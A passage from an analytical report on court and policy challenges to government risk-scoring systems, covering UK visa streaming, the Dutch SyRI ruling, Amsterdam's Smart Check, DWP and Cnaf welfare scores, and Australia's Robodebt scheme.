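Neal concluded that, on balance, the Home Office was meeting the equality duty. Every profile had an equality impact assessment, and most of the ten that inspectors read closely were good. Home Office managers said the lawsuit had made them reconsider their approach, and one called the new process "legally bulletproof".

The assessments did not always match practice. Ten of the 45 that inspectors received were past their review date, nine of them by between 17 and 65 weeks. Of the ten assessments that inspectors studied, five cited Wikipedia for statistics, and one of those cited an article about the wrong nationality. A 44-page assessment of the whole system did not mention that CARS was also sorting applicants by age. When inspectors asked a manager how the design had taken account of the equality duty, the manager replied, "It's in the EIA" (equality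 impact assessment).

Staff also sorted applications by their own methods outside the software. One office sent first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors could find no clear legal basis for this. Another had done no impact assessment for its digital notebook of warning signs, some of which involved protected characteristics. The published policy mentioned none of these practices.

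The evidence is mixed on whether the label influences the decision, which was the question that mattered most in the lawsuit. Inspectors saw no sign of influence in 81 of 100 files. In the other 19, the official had written that they had taken the routing into account, though staff said this was standard wording. A manager comparing the two systems said, "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue," which came close to admitting what the Home Office had denied in 2020.

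The Home Office (2023) replied that it had already implemented four of Neal's five recommendations, including regular reviews of the assessments and an end to practices that broke the policy.

### The successor spreads, and part of the loop remains

Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, reports on a later inspection, which Bolt directed during a second spell in the job. Between January 2024 and June 2025, CARS marked 21.2% of visit visa applications (896,185) as complex. The profiles are still secret. They rely mainly on data about asylum claims by people who had been given visas and about refusals for deception, such as false documents.

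The second set preserves a narrower form of the old loop. Officials no longer count every refusal against a country, which is an improvement, but they find forgeries by checking documents, and they check complex applications more often. In one week, the Croydon team that does these checks found 80 to 100 forgeries, more than the office had been finding before CARS. This is a good argument for targeted checks, but also a reason to distrust comparisons between nationalities that officials check closely and those they don't, unless they check a random sample of both.

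Overstaying would be a more direct measure, but the Home Office cannot reliably tell who has left the country and has not published its exit data since 2020. So CARS does not use overstaying to decide who is a risk.

CARS now covers more than visit visas. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) tells staff to use it for student visas, as they have since August 2023. UK Visas and Immigration's *Complexity application routing solution (family)* (2025) does the same for marriage and family visas. In July 2025 a minister signed an authorisation for skilled worker visas. Malhotra told Parliament that CARS for visit visas, like the tool before it, does not use AI.

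### What the exceptions leave of the ban

In immigration, British law allows much of what the ban on race discrimination would otherwise forbid. Officials may distinguish by nationality or by ethnic or national origin if a minister has authorised it, or if the Immigration Rules, which ministers make and lay before Parliament, require it. Similar exceptions apply to age, and narrower ones to disability and religion. The Equality Act also removes part of the equality duty for immigration functions. Officials need not have due regard to advancing equality of opportunity between people of different ages, nationalities or ethnic origins, but they must still have due regard to eliminating unlawful discrimination and fostering good relations.

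In practice, an authorisation makes the ban on nationality discrimination much closer to a process duty. Treating Sudanese applicants worse than Canadians is a breach, but it becomes lawful once a minister signs the right document. The Home Office must still stay within the authorisation. Extra checks on a nationality that is not on the list are unlawful unless the Immigration Rules provide for them, which is why the unofficial practice for first-time African travellers was a legal risk. None of the exceptions covers colour or sex, so they would not protect a profile that singled out women. Neal also warned of indirect discrimination, because profiles that use place of birth may disadvantage a religious or ethnic group.

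In 2026 the Home Office went further than extra scrutiny and used the Immigration Rules to bar nationals of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan from getting student visas. Prospective students challenged the ban, and Steyn (2026), in *R (Sadat & ors; Farah & ors) v Home Secretary*, dismissed their claims in August. *The visa brake judgement sheds light on Home Office decision-making* (Salmon) explains that officials looked for countries whose visa holders had made at least 100 asylum claims in a year, amounting to at least 15% of the visas issued. Bangladesh also met the test, but the Home Office postponed a decision on it, partly because a ban would do more damage to the UK's relations with it. Mrs Justice Steyn held that the method was "within the range of reasonable methodologies". She also rejected the claimants' complaint that the Home Office had ignored the effect on women.

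Another 2026 ruling upheld the suspension of the refugee family reunion route. Solicitors Journal's *High Court rejects Safe Passage International challenge to refugee family reunion suspension* says the ruling limited how far the equality duty applies to changes to the Immigration Rules. The duty still applies to how officials treat individuals. Solicitors Journal's *Rosina Davis v SSHD* reports that the Home Office breached it in the case of a Ghanaian woman detained at Heathrow.

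### Did the threat of an outcome duty work better?

The streaming tool seems to strongly support outcome duties. South Wales Police lost in the Court of Appeal under a process duty and later went back to scanning crowds. The Home Office stopped using its tool everywhere without a court judgment, four days before the South Wales Police ruling. For a while it also removed nationality from most of the sorting, which changed the system as well as its paperwork.

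It is difficult to say how much the ban on discrimination contributed to this. The claim also relied on irrationality and the missing data protection assessment, and the Home Office might have lost on either. A hearing might also have forced it to reveal more about its list. Its lawyers said that the pandemic had cut the number of applications, which made it a convenient time for a redesign, and that officials had already stopped using the tool for many kinds of visa. That explanation was in the Home Office's interest, but it is plausible, because withdrawing a sorting tool is much easier when few people are travelling.

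The ban gave the claimants one clear advantage over Bridges. They did not need to measure anything, because nationality was an input to the tool and the Home Office had said so. Nobody tells facial recognition software to treat Black passers-by differently, so a claim against it would be for indirect discrimination and would depend on test results. The Home Office's quick retreat is therefore better evidence about systems that openly use a protected characteristic than about outcome duties in general.

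The retreat also ended when travel recovered and the Home Office resumed using nationality under the Act's exception. The lasting changes are narrower profiles, a stricter definition of which refusals count, and many impact assessments. It is unknown whether applicants from listed countries get fairer decisions, because Neal reported how long complex applications took but not how often officials refused them, so his figures can't be compared with Bolt's. A judgment in 2020 might have settled how far a risk label can influence an official before it goes beyond "more rigorous examination". CARS raises the same question, and no court has answered it.

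## The duty to be open to checking: welfare risk scoring in the Netherlands, Britain and France

The Home Office kept its list of countries secret from visa applicants, and welfare agencies have often been as secretive about the scores they use to choose claimants for investigation. In the Netherlands, Britain and France, the central complaint was that nobody outside the agency could check the score.

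### How SyRI worked

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (risk indication system), was a Dutch government system for finding people to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes its forerunners. In one, which began in 2005, officials checked the living arrangements of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities against water companies' consumption figures. Parliament gave SyRI its own legal basis from January 2014.

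A SyRI project had four steps:

1. At least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. They had to name the data they would supply and the risk model they wanted.
2. A government-designated foundation linked the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and anyone above a cut-off became a "potential hit".
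3. The foundation restored the names of the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which were worth investigating.
4. The minister sent a risk report on each of those people to the participating bodies. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. People could look in the register, but only if they thought to ask. The law listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including tax, debts, housing, education and pensions. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that would fall outside them.

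Of the 21 projects completed with SyRI and its forerunners between 2008 and 2014, 19 targeted neighbourhoods, and the State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, report that critics saw a "surveillance state for the poor". The claimants also described a feedback loop like the one in visa sorting, in which investigations in poor districts confirm those districts' reputation.

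### The judgment of February 2020

Several civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First, sued the State. They argued that SyRI breached the right to private life under Article 8.

The court first tried to establish what SyRI was, but could not. The State said that the system compared existing files using a "simple decision tree" and neither learned nor predicted. But it withheld the risk model, the indicators, the data used in each project and the evidence that the model worked. It said that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. The judges assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks), but noted that the law would allow it.

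The court then accepted most of the State's case for having a system like SyRI. Fraud was costing hundreds of millions of euros a year, and public support for welfare depends partly on catching it. The claimants said that SyRI projects had achieved nothing, but the court replied that the State did not have to prove beforehand that the system was effective.

The court did not decide whether the rules met the "quality of law" requirement, which decided the South Wales police case, because it thought the legislation failed the next test, necessity, anyway. Necessity requires a fair balance between the public interest and the individual's rights, and the court found no such balance, for three main reasons.

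The first was that nobody could verify how the system chose people. People named in a risk report would struggle to defend themselves against it, and everyone else had no way to tell whether the State had processed their data properly. The court also saw a real risk that the system made links based on poverty or an immigrant background, but could not judge whether the safeguards dealt with this. The State pointed to the analysts who checked each hit, but the court considered this insufficient because their method was secret too.

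The second reason was that the system used a large amount of data without any independent check beforehand. Each public body assessed only whether its own files were necessary, and nobody independent looked at the effect of linking them all. A national steering group advised the minister, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister could ignore its advice.

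The third was the data protection impact assessment. The State had carried out one for the legislation as a whole, before the current European data protection law took effect, but none for the individual projects. There had been only five projects under the 2014 law, so assessing each would not have been a great burden.

The court declared that the section of the act on SyRI, and the chapter of the decree that implemented it, had no binding effect for the successful groups and the people whose interests they represented. One of those groups, Privacy First, represents all citizens. The court left in place a neighbouring section that allows the same agencies to share data. It refused to order the State to release the risk models, because the claimants could seek them in the administrative courts, and it refused to order the destruction of the data.

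### Process or result?

The SyRI ruling was mainly about process, although the court reached it through a substantive test, fair balance. The judges had no evidence of wrongful flags and did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. They objected that the law gave nobody a way to check for either. A new law that required the government to publish the indicators and obtain independent approval might have satisfied them, even if the system still sent investigators to the same streets.

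The ruling nevertheless went further than *Bridges*, the South Wales case, in two ways. First, the court in The Hague counted the State's secrecy against the intrusion itself, whereas the judges in *Bridges* thought the intrusion was justified and counted the police's ignorance against them only on the equality duty. Second, SyRI could not operate without the provisions the court had set aside, whereas South Wales Police could write better rules and carry on.

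The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. The ruling therefore had an effect at two of the five levels of change, the rules and the extent of use. The model never became public, and nobody measured its errors.

### After SyRI

The government had a broader data-sharing bill, which critics called "Super SyRI". Appelman and colleagues thought it was arguably more invasive than the law the court had struck down. Parliament passed an amended version in 2024 as the law on data processing by partnerships. It names four partnerships, which deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people who need both care and supervision. The law shows how little the judgment restricted data sharing in general, though it does not simply revive SyRI, since it is not a welfare scoring law.

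The SyRI ruling did not directly affect the risk scores that cities ran themselves. Rotterdam used machine learning to rank its benefit recipients until 2021, when it stopped after criticism from the city's audit office. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained and tested the model, and reported in 2023 that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch, among others. The SyRI judges had suspected this kind of problem, but showing it required access to the model.

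### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a model, Smart Check, that would pass this kind of inspection. It scored applications for social assistance and flagged some for staff to investigate further. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, which had access to the project, reported on it in June 2025.

The designers used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. They left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes, which can act as a substitute for ethnicity. They chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff could see what had raised a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

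Although the model did not use nationality, in tests its first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The team then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less, which largely closed the gap in the test data. The city also consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, which opposed the project and questioned why the city wanted to treat applicants as suspects at all.

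The live trial ran for about three months in 2023 and covered roughly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, ended the project.

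A gap can reverse like this because reweighting corrects for the patterns in old files, and new applicants may differ from the people in them. A trial of this size also measures bias imprecisely. If it included 300 honest applicants from each of two groups, and the model had a 30% probability of flagging each applicant, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points. Amsterdam could therefore be fairly sure that its correction had not worked as planned, but less sure how large the new bias was.

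The city stopped because the model did not meet the standard for results that the city had set itself, not because a court ordered it to. The city had consulted, assessed the risks and measured the errors, so it would have had a strong defence to any claim that it had not considered discrimination, and it could probably have kept improving the model. The project changed the documents, the model and the measured results, and the decision to stop ended the model's use. But caseworkers then went back to selecting applicants by their own judgment, and the first version of the model had learned its bias from data on past investigations by staff, so switching off a biased model makes selection fairer only if the method that replaces it is less biased.

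### Britain: a fairness analysis with the answers missing

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. In the meantime they can ask for a repayable advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag requests for advances that may be fraudulent, and staff review the flagged requests before paying.

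In February 2024 the department analysed the model's fairness and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not tested for race, sex or religion, among other characteristics. The public learned this only because Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported it in December 2024. The department said the model raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person always made the final decision.

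A member of staff can prevent a wrongful refusal but not the harm caused by delay, since someone who needs the advance for food or rent is worse off for every day the check takes. The Court of Appeal also rejected the same argument in *Bridges*. But the department had at least tried to find out about bias, so on that point it was in a better position than South Wales Police.

The released documents did not show which ages or nationalities the model flagged too often, so a Bulgarian or a 60-year-old who wanted to allege indirect discrimination could not tell whether the disparity helped or hurt their group. A claim under the equality duty would be easier to start, but the department could answer it by pointing to the analysis.

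In 2021 the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, with help from Foxglove, threatened legal action over the department's use of software that it believed picked out disabled people for fraud investigations. Neither that dispute nor the later one about advances appears to have produced a ruling on the software. So far, the public has learned more from requests for documents than from threats of judicial review.

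The department is now testing a model on a larger group of claimants. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model helps choose claims for Targeted Case Review, and that staff will make all decisions. Researchers warned that it could disadvantage some claimants. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, these reviews check whether people are getting the right amount, so they may uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud.

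In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and the rates for each protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answered that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The statement may be accurate, because a model that passes a claim to an official does not refer it directly, and a review is not officially a fraud investigation. But a department that answers this way can use a model to pick people for scrutiny without having to publish anything about whom it picks.

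Reviews can be hard on people, however they are selected. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose doctor had told the department that she was a suicide risk. Her first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. A complaints body found that the department had given her wrong advice. Officials are supposed to leave six months between reviews, but they began a second less than three months later and a third in November 2026. There is no evidence that software chose her, but her case shows why a wrong selection can do harm even if every later decision is correct.

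The clearest change in Britain is that the department now has a fairness analysis, part of which is public. The trial may lead to wider use of scoring. The department has measured some results by group, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether the disparity has shrunk or whether anyone has changed the model in response to it.

### France: thirteen million scores a month

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) runs the family branch of French social security, which pays child, housing and minimum income benefits. Every month its algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million household scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. In October 2024 the group and 14 other organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest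 administrative court. Ten more have since joined, including trade unions and the European Network Against Racism.

The score estimates how likely a household is to have been overpaid. Local offices also check files when the data contain an inconsistency or when somebody reports one. Cnaf (2026) explains that a check normally covers the whole file instead of a single benefit. In 2021 the score led to 254,158 checks on about 1.9% of households.

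Investigators work from a list ordered by score. They do not see the scores, but the agency's ethics committee noted in November 2025 that they check nearly every file in the top 1%. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' latest brief, quotes this among several admissions it uses against the agency.

Cnaf introduced a new version in January 2026 and published its code on 15 January. Cnaf (2025) describes a model with 17 variables about the household, its income, its benefits and changes in its file. In tests, a larger share of checked files had a substantial overpayment with the new model than with the 2018 version, and the average overpayment was larger. Cnaf then built a second model because French benefit forms now arrive with the claimant's income already filled in. One model covers the months before this change, the other covers the months after it, and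 a formula combines the two.

Each variable has an odds ratio, which shows how much it multiplies the odds of an overpayment, compared with a reference household. The claimants' brief lists the variables that raise the score. The table gives some examples, followed in the last row by a fact that lowers it:

| Fact about the household | Odds ratio, income not prefilled | Odds ratio, income prefilled |
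|---|---|---|
| Partner does not work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits of €200–1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Minimum income benefit started or stopped at least twice in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Odds ratios multiply. If a reference household has a 5% chance of a substantial overpayment, its odds are 1 to 19. Under the first model, a couple has odds 1.3 × 1.5 × 2.7, or about 5.3, times as high if one partner does not work and they receive €800 a month in benefits, including €260 of in-work benefit. That gives them a probability of about 22%. A household on twice the minimum wage has half the reference odds, which gives a probability of about 2.6%. An investigator who starts at the top of the list will reach the couple long before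 the higher-earning household.

None of this implies that the couple are dishonest. In-work benefit depends on earnings that change monthly, so it is easy to overpay. A household that receives little money from Cnaf cannot have been overpaid by much. The score largely measures how complicated a family's entitlement is. Prefilled forms address the cause of overpayments more directly, because they take income from employers' records. In an April 2026 press file, Cnaf said that claimants had approved 96% of the forms without asking for a change, though some may have approved mistakes they had not noticed.

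### The discrimination claims

French law bans discrimination on more grounds than British law, including family situation and economic vulnerability. The claimants say the score discriminates directly, because it explicitly uses facts such as low income or the presence of an older child to raise a household's score. Cnaf replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The claimants accept that use, but argue that using the facts to choose whom to investigate treats the family less favourably. This distinction is persuasive, because a fact needed to calculate benefits may not be needed to select households for investigation.

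The indirect discrimination claim rests on the agency's own study from October 2025, which compared the households with the highest 5% of scores with all households. Under both the old and the new model, single parents, especially single mothers, and families with a parent from outside the European Union were over-represented in the top group. So were unemployed people and people earning no more than the minimum wage. The published variables that raise the score do not include sex or nationality, so these disparities must come from other variables that correlate with them. In an earlier brief, published by the social workers' association ANAS, the claimants also argued that targeting single parents is direct sex discrimination.

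Cnaf told the court that its study was neither reliable nor significant, which is odd because its own statistics department carried out the study and covered all claimants. Its better argument is that any selection method burdens some group. It says the model tends "by construction" to select low-income households more often than wealthier ones, but selects those with no income less often, and that choosing at random or by the largest payments would burden other groups.

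The study shows who gets high scores but not who gets them wrongly, which is a weakness, though not the one Cnaf alleges. If checks found overpayments equally often among single mothers and other households with high scores, Cnaf could argue that it had looked where the errors were. That defence would be much weaker if checks on single mothers found nothing far more often. Cnaf's investigators record what they find, so it should be able to calculate how often checks on each group find nothing. Random checks on households without high scores would show which errors the score misses.

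The claimants' other main argument concerns automated decisions. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect people, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision. Cnaf says an official decides whether to open a check. But if investigators check almost everyone in the top 1%, the official seems to add little. The SyRI judges avoided ruling on whether a risk report was an automated decision, although they held that it significantly affected the person.

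### A new model in the middle of a lawsuit

Cnaf replaced the 2018 model while the Conseil d'État was considering a September 2024 refusal to abandon it. In Britain, similar changes during lawsuits meant that no court ruled on the Metropolitan Police's old policy or on the visa streaming tool. French procedure makes it harder to avoid a ruling this way. Since a 2021 decision, if a challenge to a rule as originally made fails, claimants can still ask the judges whether the rule later became unlawful. The claimants in the Cnaf case have asked the Conseil d'État to consider this for the period from January 2026 if their main arguments fail.

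In October 2025, France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, sent the court an opinion that the claimants say confirmed the discrimination. They want the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling could settle the law for every member state. The written stage was due to close at the end of January 2026, with a hearing in the spring. There appears to be no ruling yet.

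The lawsuit has coincided with Cnaf publishing its code and an explanatory note and changing its model. The lawsuit cannot fully explain the new model, because Cnaf also had to adapt to prefilled forms and wanted better targeting. But its ethics committee was thinking about litigation. Cnaf (2025) records a warning of the high risk of lawsuits across Europe, and the view that a debate about random checks would be difficult to avoid. Measured results changed much less, since the groups over-represented among the old model's highest scores are also over-represented among the new model's.

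### The case for secrecy

All three governments have argued that openness helps people cheat. The Dutch State said people would change their behaviour if they knew the risk indicators. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that fraud was becoming more sophisticated and that Cnaf had to prevent people from designing ways round the checks. A memo by the union CGT Finances quotes Cnaf as calling disclosure a threat to public security, because fraudsters could assemble files that avoided the criteria. In Britain, the DWP withheld the details of its fairness analysis.

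This concern is reasonable for some indicators. If a score flags anyone who claims more than a certain sum for childcare, a fraudster who knows the limit will claim slightly less. The exact cut-off is useful to someone inventing a claim, but honest claimants have little use for it.

But the argument works badly for most of what these scores contain. A single mother cannot stop being one to lower her score, and if she hides a partner she is committing the fraud the agency is looking for. Some changes in behaviour would even be welcome. The Dutch government's published examples of suspicious facts included a bank account that the tax authority knew about and the benefit office did not. Someone who reads this and declares the account has done what the law requires. Many of the overpayments Cnaf looks for are also likely to be honest mistakes rather than planned.

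Agencies can also let outsiders check a score without telling the public how to evade it. A court or regulator could examine the model in confidence, which the Dutch State did not offer the judges in The Hague. An agency can also publish how often it wrongly flags people in each group and keep the indicators secret. Claimants need these error rates for a discrimination claim, and fraudsters learn almost nothing from them. Cnaf has released its code but not its error rates, which the code does not reveal.

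The French release also tests the argument for secrecy. Anyone can now read the coefficients of a score that still selects households for checks. If publication helps fraudsters, the checks should find fewer overpayments over the next year or two, after allowing for the effect of prefilled forms. If they don't, other agencies will find it harder to justify keeping their coefficients secret. Cnaf was still defending secrecy in a court filing of 20 January 2026, five days after it published the code. The claimants had asked for the 2018 model, which scored French families until the end of 2025, and had not received it by the time of their last brief.

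## Duties of accuracy and legality: Robodebt in Australia and prison risk tools in Canada

The campaigners who challenged welfare scores in the Netherlands and France struggled because outsiders could not see how the scores worked. Deanna Amato, an Australian local government worker, could prove a government system wrong without knowing anything about its design. The system, known as Robodebt, calculated that she owed $2,924.28 in overpaid student benefit, but her old pay records showed that the true overpayment was $1.48.

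Robodebt compared tax records with benefit records and sent out bills, rather than scoring people for fraud, so the legal question was whether people owed the money. In Canada, a prisoner named Jeffrey Ewert challenged tests that estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, relying on a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to make information about prisoners accurate.

### How averaging created debts

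Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, calculates many of them separately for each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings for the fortnight, and earnings above a certain level reduce their payment. The tax office usually has only the total that each employer paid a person over a whole year. Centrelink had compared the two sets of records since 2001. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), by two of Amato's lawyers, explains that if the records disagreed and the person could not say why, staff used to ask the employer or bank for fortnightly figures before raising a debt.

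Under Robodebt, which began in July 2015, they no longer did so. Centrelink wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year, recalculated the benefit and demanded the difference, often with a 10% penalty. Centrelink could raise 20,000 potential debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year.

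Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and each dollar earned above $200 reduces it by 50 cents. A woman works full-time in a café for half the year, earning $1,800 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then starts a degree, keeps a few shifts worth $200 a fortnight and correctly claims the full $600. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The benefit at that income would be only $200, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $400 in each of her 13 fortnights as a student. It bills her for $5,200, although she owes nothing.

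Amato's bill came from the same arithmetic, which the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out. She had earned $24,811 from one café over 366 days, an average of $67.79 a day, or $949.05 a fortnight. That average was nearly four times what she earned in the fortnights when she received the benefit, because she had switched to casual work when she began studying. Averaging is accurate for people with steady wages, but 79% of those affected by Robodebt were on benefits for students or people looking for work, whose earnings tend to be irregular.

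Robodebt was only partly automated, and in Amato's case an official made the decision. But under the manual, officials were not to rely on the income a person had reported without verification, while the averaged tax figure could count as suitable evidence. The official first assessed Amato's file in February 2018, telephoned her twice without reaching her, and determined the debt just over 27 hours after that first assessment. Centrelink had been writing to an address she had left in 2014, and in September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She learned of this from her accountant in January 2019.

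### Why the debts were unlawful

Under Australian law, an overpayment is a debt to the government "if, and only if" a provision of the Social Security Act makes it one. The relevant provision covers money a person was not entitled to receive. Entitlement depends on income in a particular fortnight, so an annual total cannot show that a debt exists. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) added that Parliament had allowed officials to average income for certain other purposes, but not this one, and had given them powers to demand records from employers and banks. In Amato's case, officials used those powers only after she sued, writing to her employer and her bank on 9 July 2019 and receiving both answers by 23 July.

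This was an outcome duty, because Centrelink could send every letter, make both telephone calls and follow its manual exactly, and still break the law by demanding money that nobody owed. The duty also covered the evidence for a debt, so a debt based only on averaging was invalid even if the recipient had under-reported their earnings and the amount was about right. Claimants therefore did not have to show how often the system was wrong.

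Before Amato sued, Victoria Legal Aid brought a case in February 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, whose alleged debt was $3,725.04. Centrelink cut the debt to $602.87 within a week, then to zero after a second recalculation without averaging. The government then argued that the court had no dispute left to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought Amato's case that June. Centrelink cancelled her debt too and returned her money, but her lawyers argued that she was still entitled to interest (eventually $92) on the seized refund, and that the court could not decide this without deciding whether the seizure was lawful.

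Amato's lawyers filed their full argument on 11 November 2019. Eight days later, news organisations reported that Centrelink would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government confirmed that the change followed legal advice about the court challenges. This is much clearer evidence that litigation caused a change than exists for the British visa tool. On 27 November the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that the demand for payment was invalid. The court's orders, as quoted in the Canberra Times, said there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of even earnings. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of the tax refund were unlawful.

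### What the government paid back

The law firm Gordon Legal began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, eight days before the Amato orders. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) give the sums in Australian dollars.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people | $1,763 million |
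| Money collected from about 381,000 of them, which the government promised in 2020 to refund | $751 million |
| First settlement, 2021, including legal costs | $112 million |
| Second settlement, June 2026: compensation | Up to $475 million |
| Second settlement: legal and administrative costs | Up to $73.5 million |

The first settlement was mainly interest on money the government had held, and averaged less than $300 a person. Justice Murphy, who approved it, doubted that the government owed the claimants the duty of care that a claim for distress would require. He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the system was unlawful.

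A public inquiry then released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In 2024 two members of the class applied to appeal against the first settlement so that they could allege misfeasance in public office, which roughly means that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or recklessly disregarded both possibilities. The government settled again before any court ruled on the allegation. Most people who qualify can choose either a fixed payment, of $1,750 or $1,000, or an individual assessment, which may bring more. The new settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt had materially contributed to. Individual payments should finish by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

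The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. The total appears to combine the withdrawn debts and the two settlements. If so, about $1 billion of it is money the government demanded without any right to it and never collected.

The settlements, including the one in 2026, excluded a large group of people who had received the letters and whose payslips showed a real overpayment. Their debts were lawful, however distressing the demands had been, and Murphy thought their claims would probably fail.

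### How officials handled the legal warnings

The inquiry was a Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses to give evidence. In the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The 2026 judgment reproduces much of this account.

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wanted the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that benefits legally depended on actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the two departments' ministers in writing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the document and agreed that officials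 should develop the plan and pursue the legislation it needed.

By 3 March the official papers no longer mentioned the legal problem. The proposal for Cabinet said the plan needed no legislation, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had apparently been reversed. Morrison rejected the findings against him. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the May 2015 budget projected savings of $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, most of it from Robodebt.

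Holmes thought it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how lawyers at Social Services sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging. The outside firm Clayton Utz advised in 2018 that the law did not allow it, but the department's lawyers did not promptly pass this on. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, was asked for advice only in August 2019, when Amato's case was already before the court.

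### Why a clear legal limit did not stop the scheme

The limit was clear enough that the government's own lawyers had identified it before the scheme began. But Robodebt ran for more than four years, and most of that time passed before anyone took it to court. Averaging ended about nine months after Masterton filed her claim.

A recipient who thought a debt was wrong could ask for a formal internal review, but Centrelink often diverted these requests into informal reassessments, and only 1.1% of debts were formally reviewed. Officials who did carry out reviews often used averaging again. Recipients could then go to a tribunal, which had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017, but each decision settled only one person's debt. The government kept using averaging and did not appeal to a court, where a ruling could have applied to everyone. Masterton's case shows that the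 government could also avoid a court ruling by cancelling the debt of the person who sued. Cancelling a debt cost it only a few thousand dollars, and it avoided the risk that a ruling would end the whole scheme.

The size of the debts also discouraged lawsuits. Amato would have been unwise to pay a private lawyer to dispute a debt of about $3,000, but she had help from a publicly funded legal service. Gordon Legal ran the class action on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to pay the government's costs if the court ordered the claimants to do so. Murphy doubted that the case could have gone ahead otherwise.

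Process rules did not help either. The Cabinet Handbook already required ministers to describe risks in enough detail for Cabinet to make an informed decision, and to take responsibility for the accuracy of their submissions. The same officials who left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal would presumably have written any assessment of Robodebt. A rule requiring the lawyers' advice to be published or sent straight to Cabinet might have worked better, because it would not have relied on the scheme's promoters to describe its legal problems.

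### Untested risk tools in Canadian prisons

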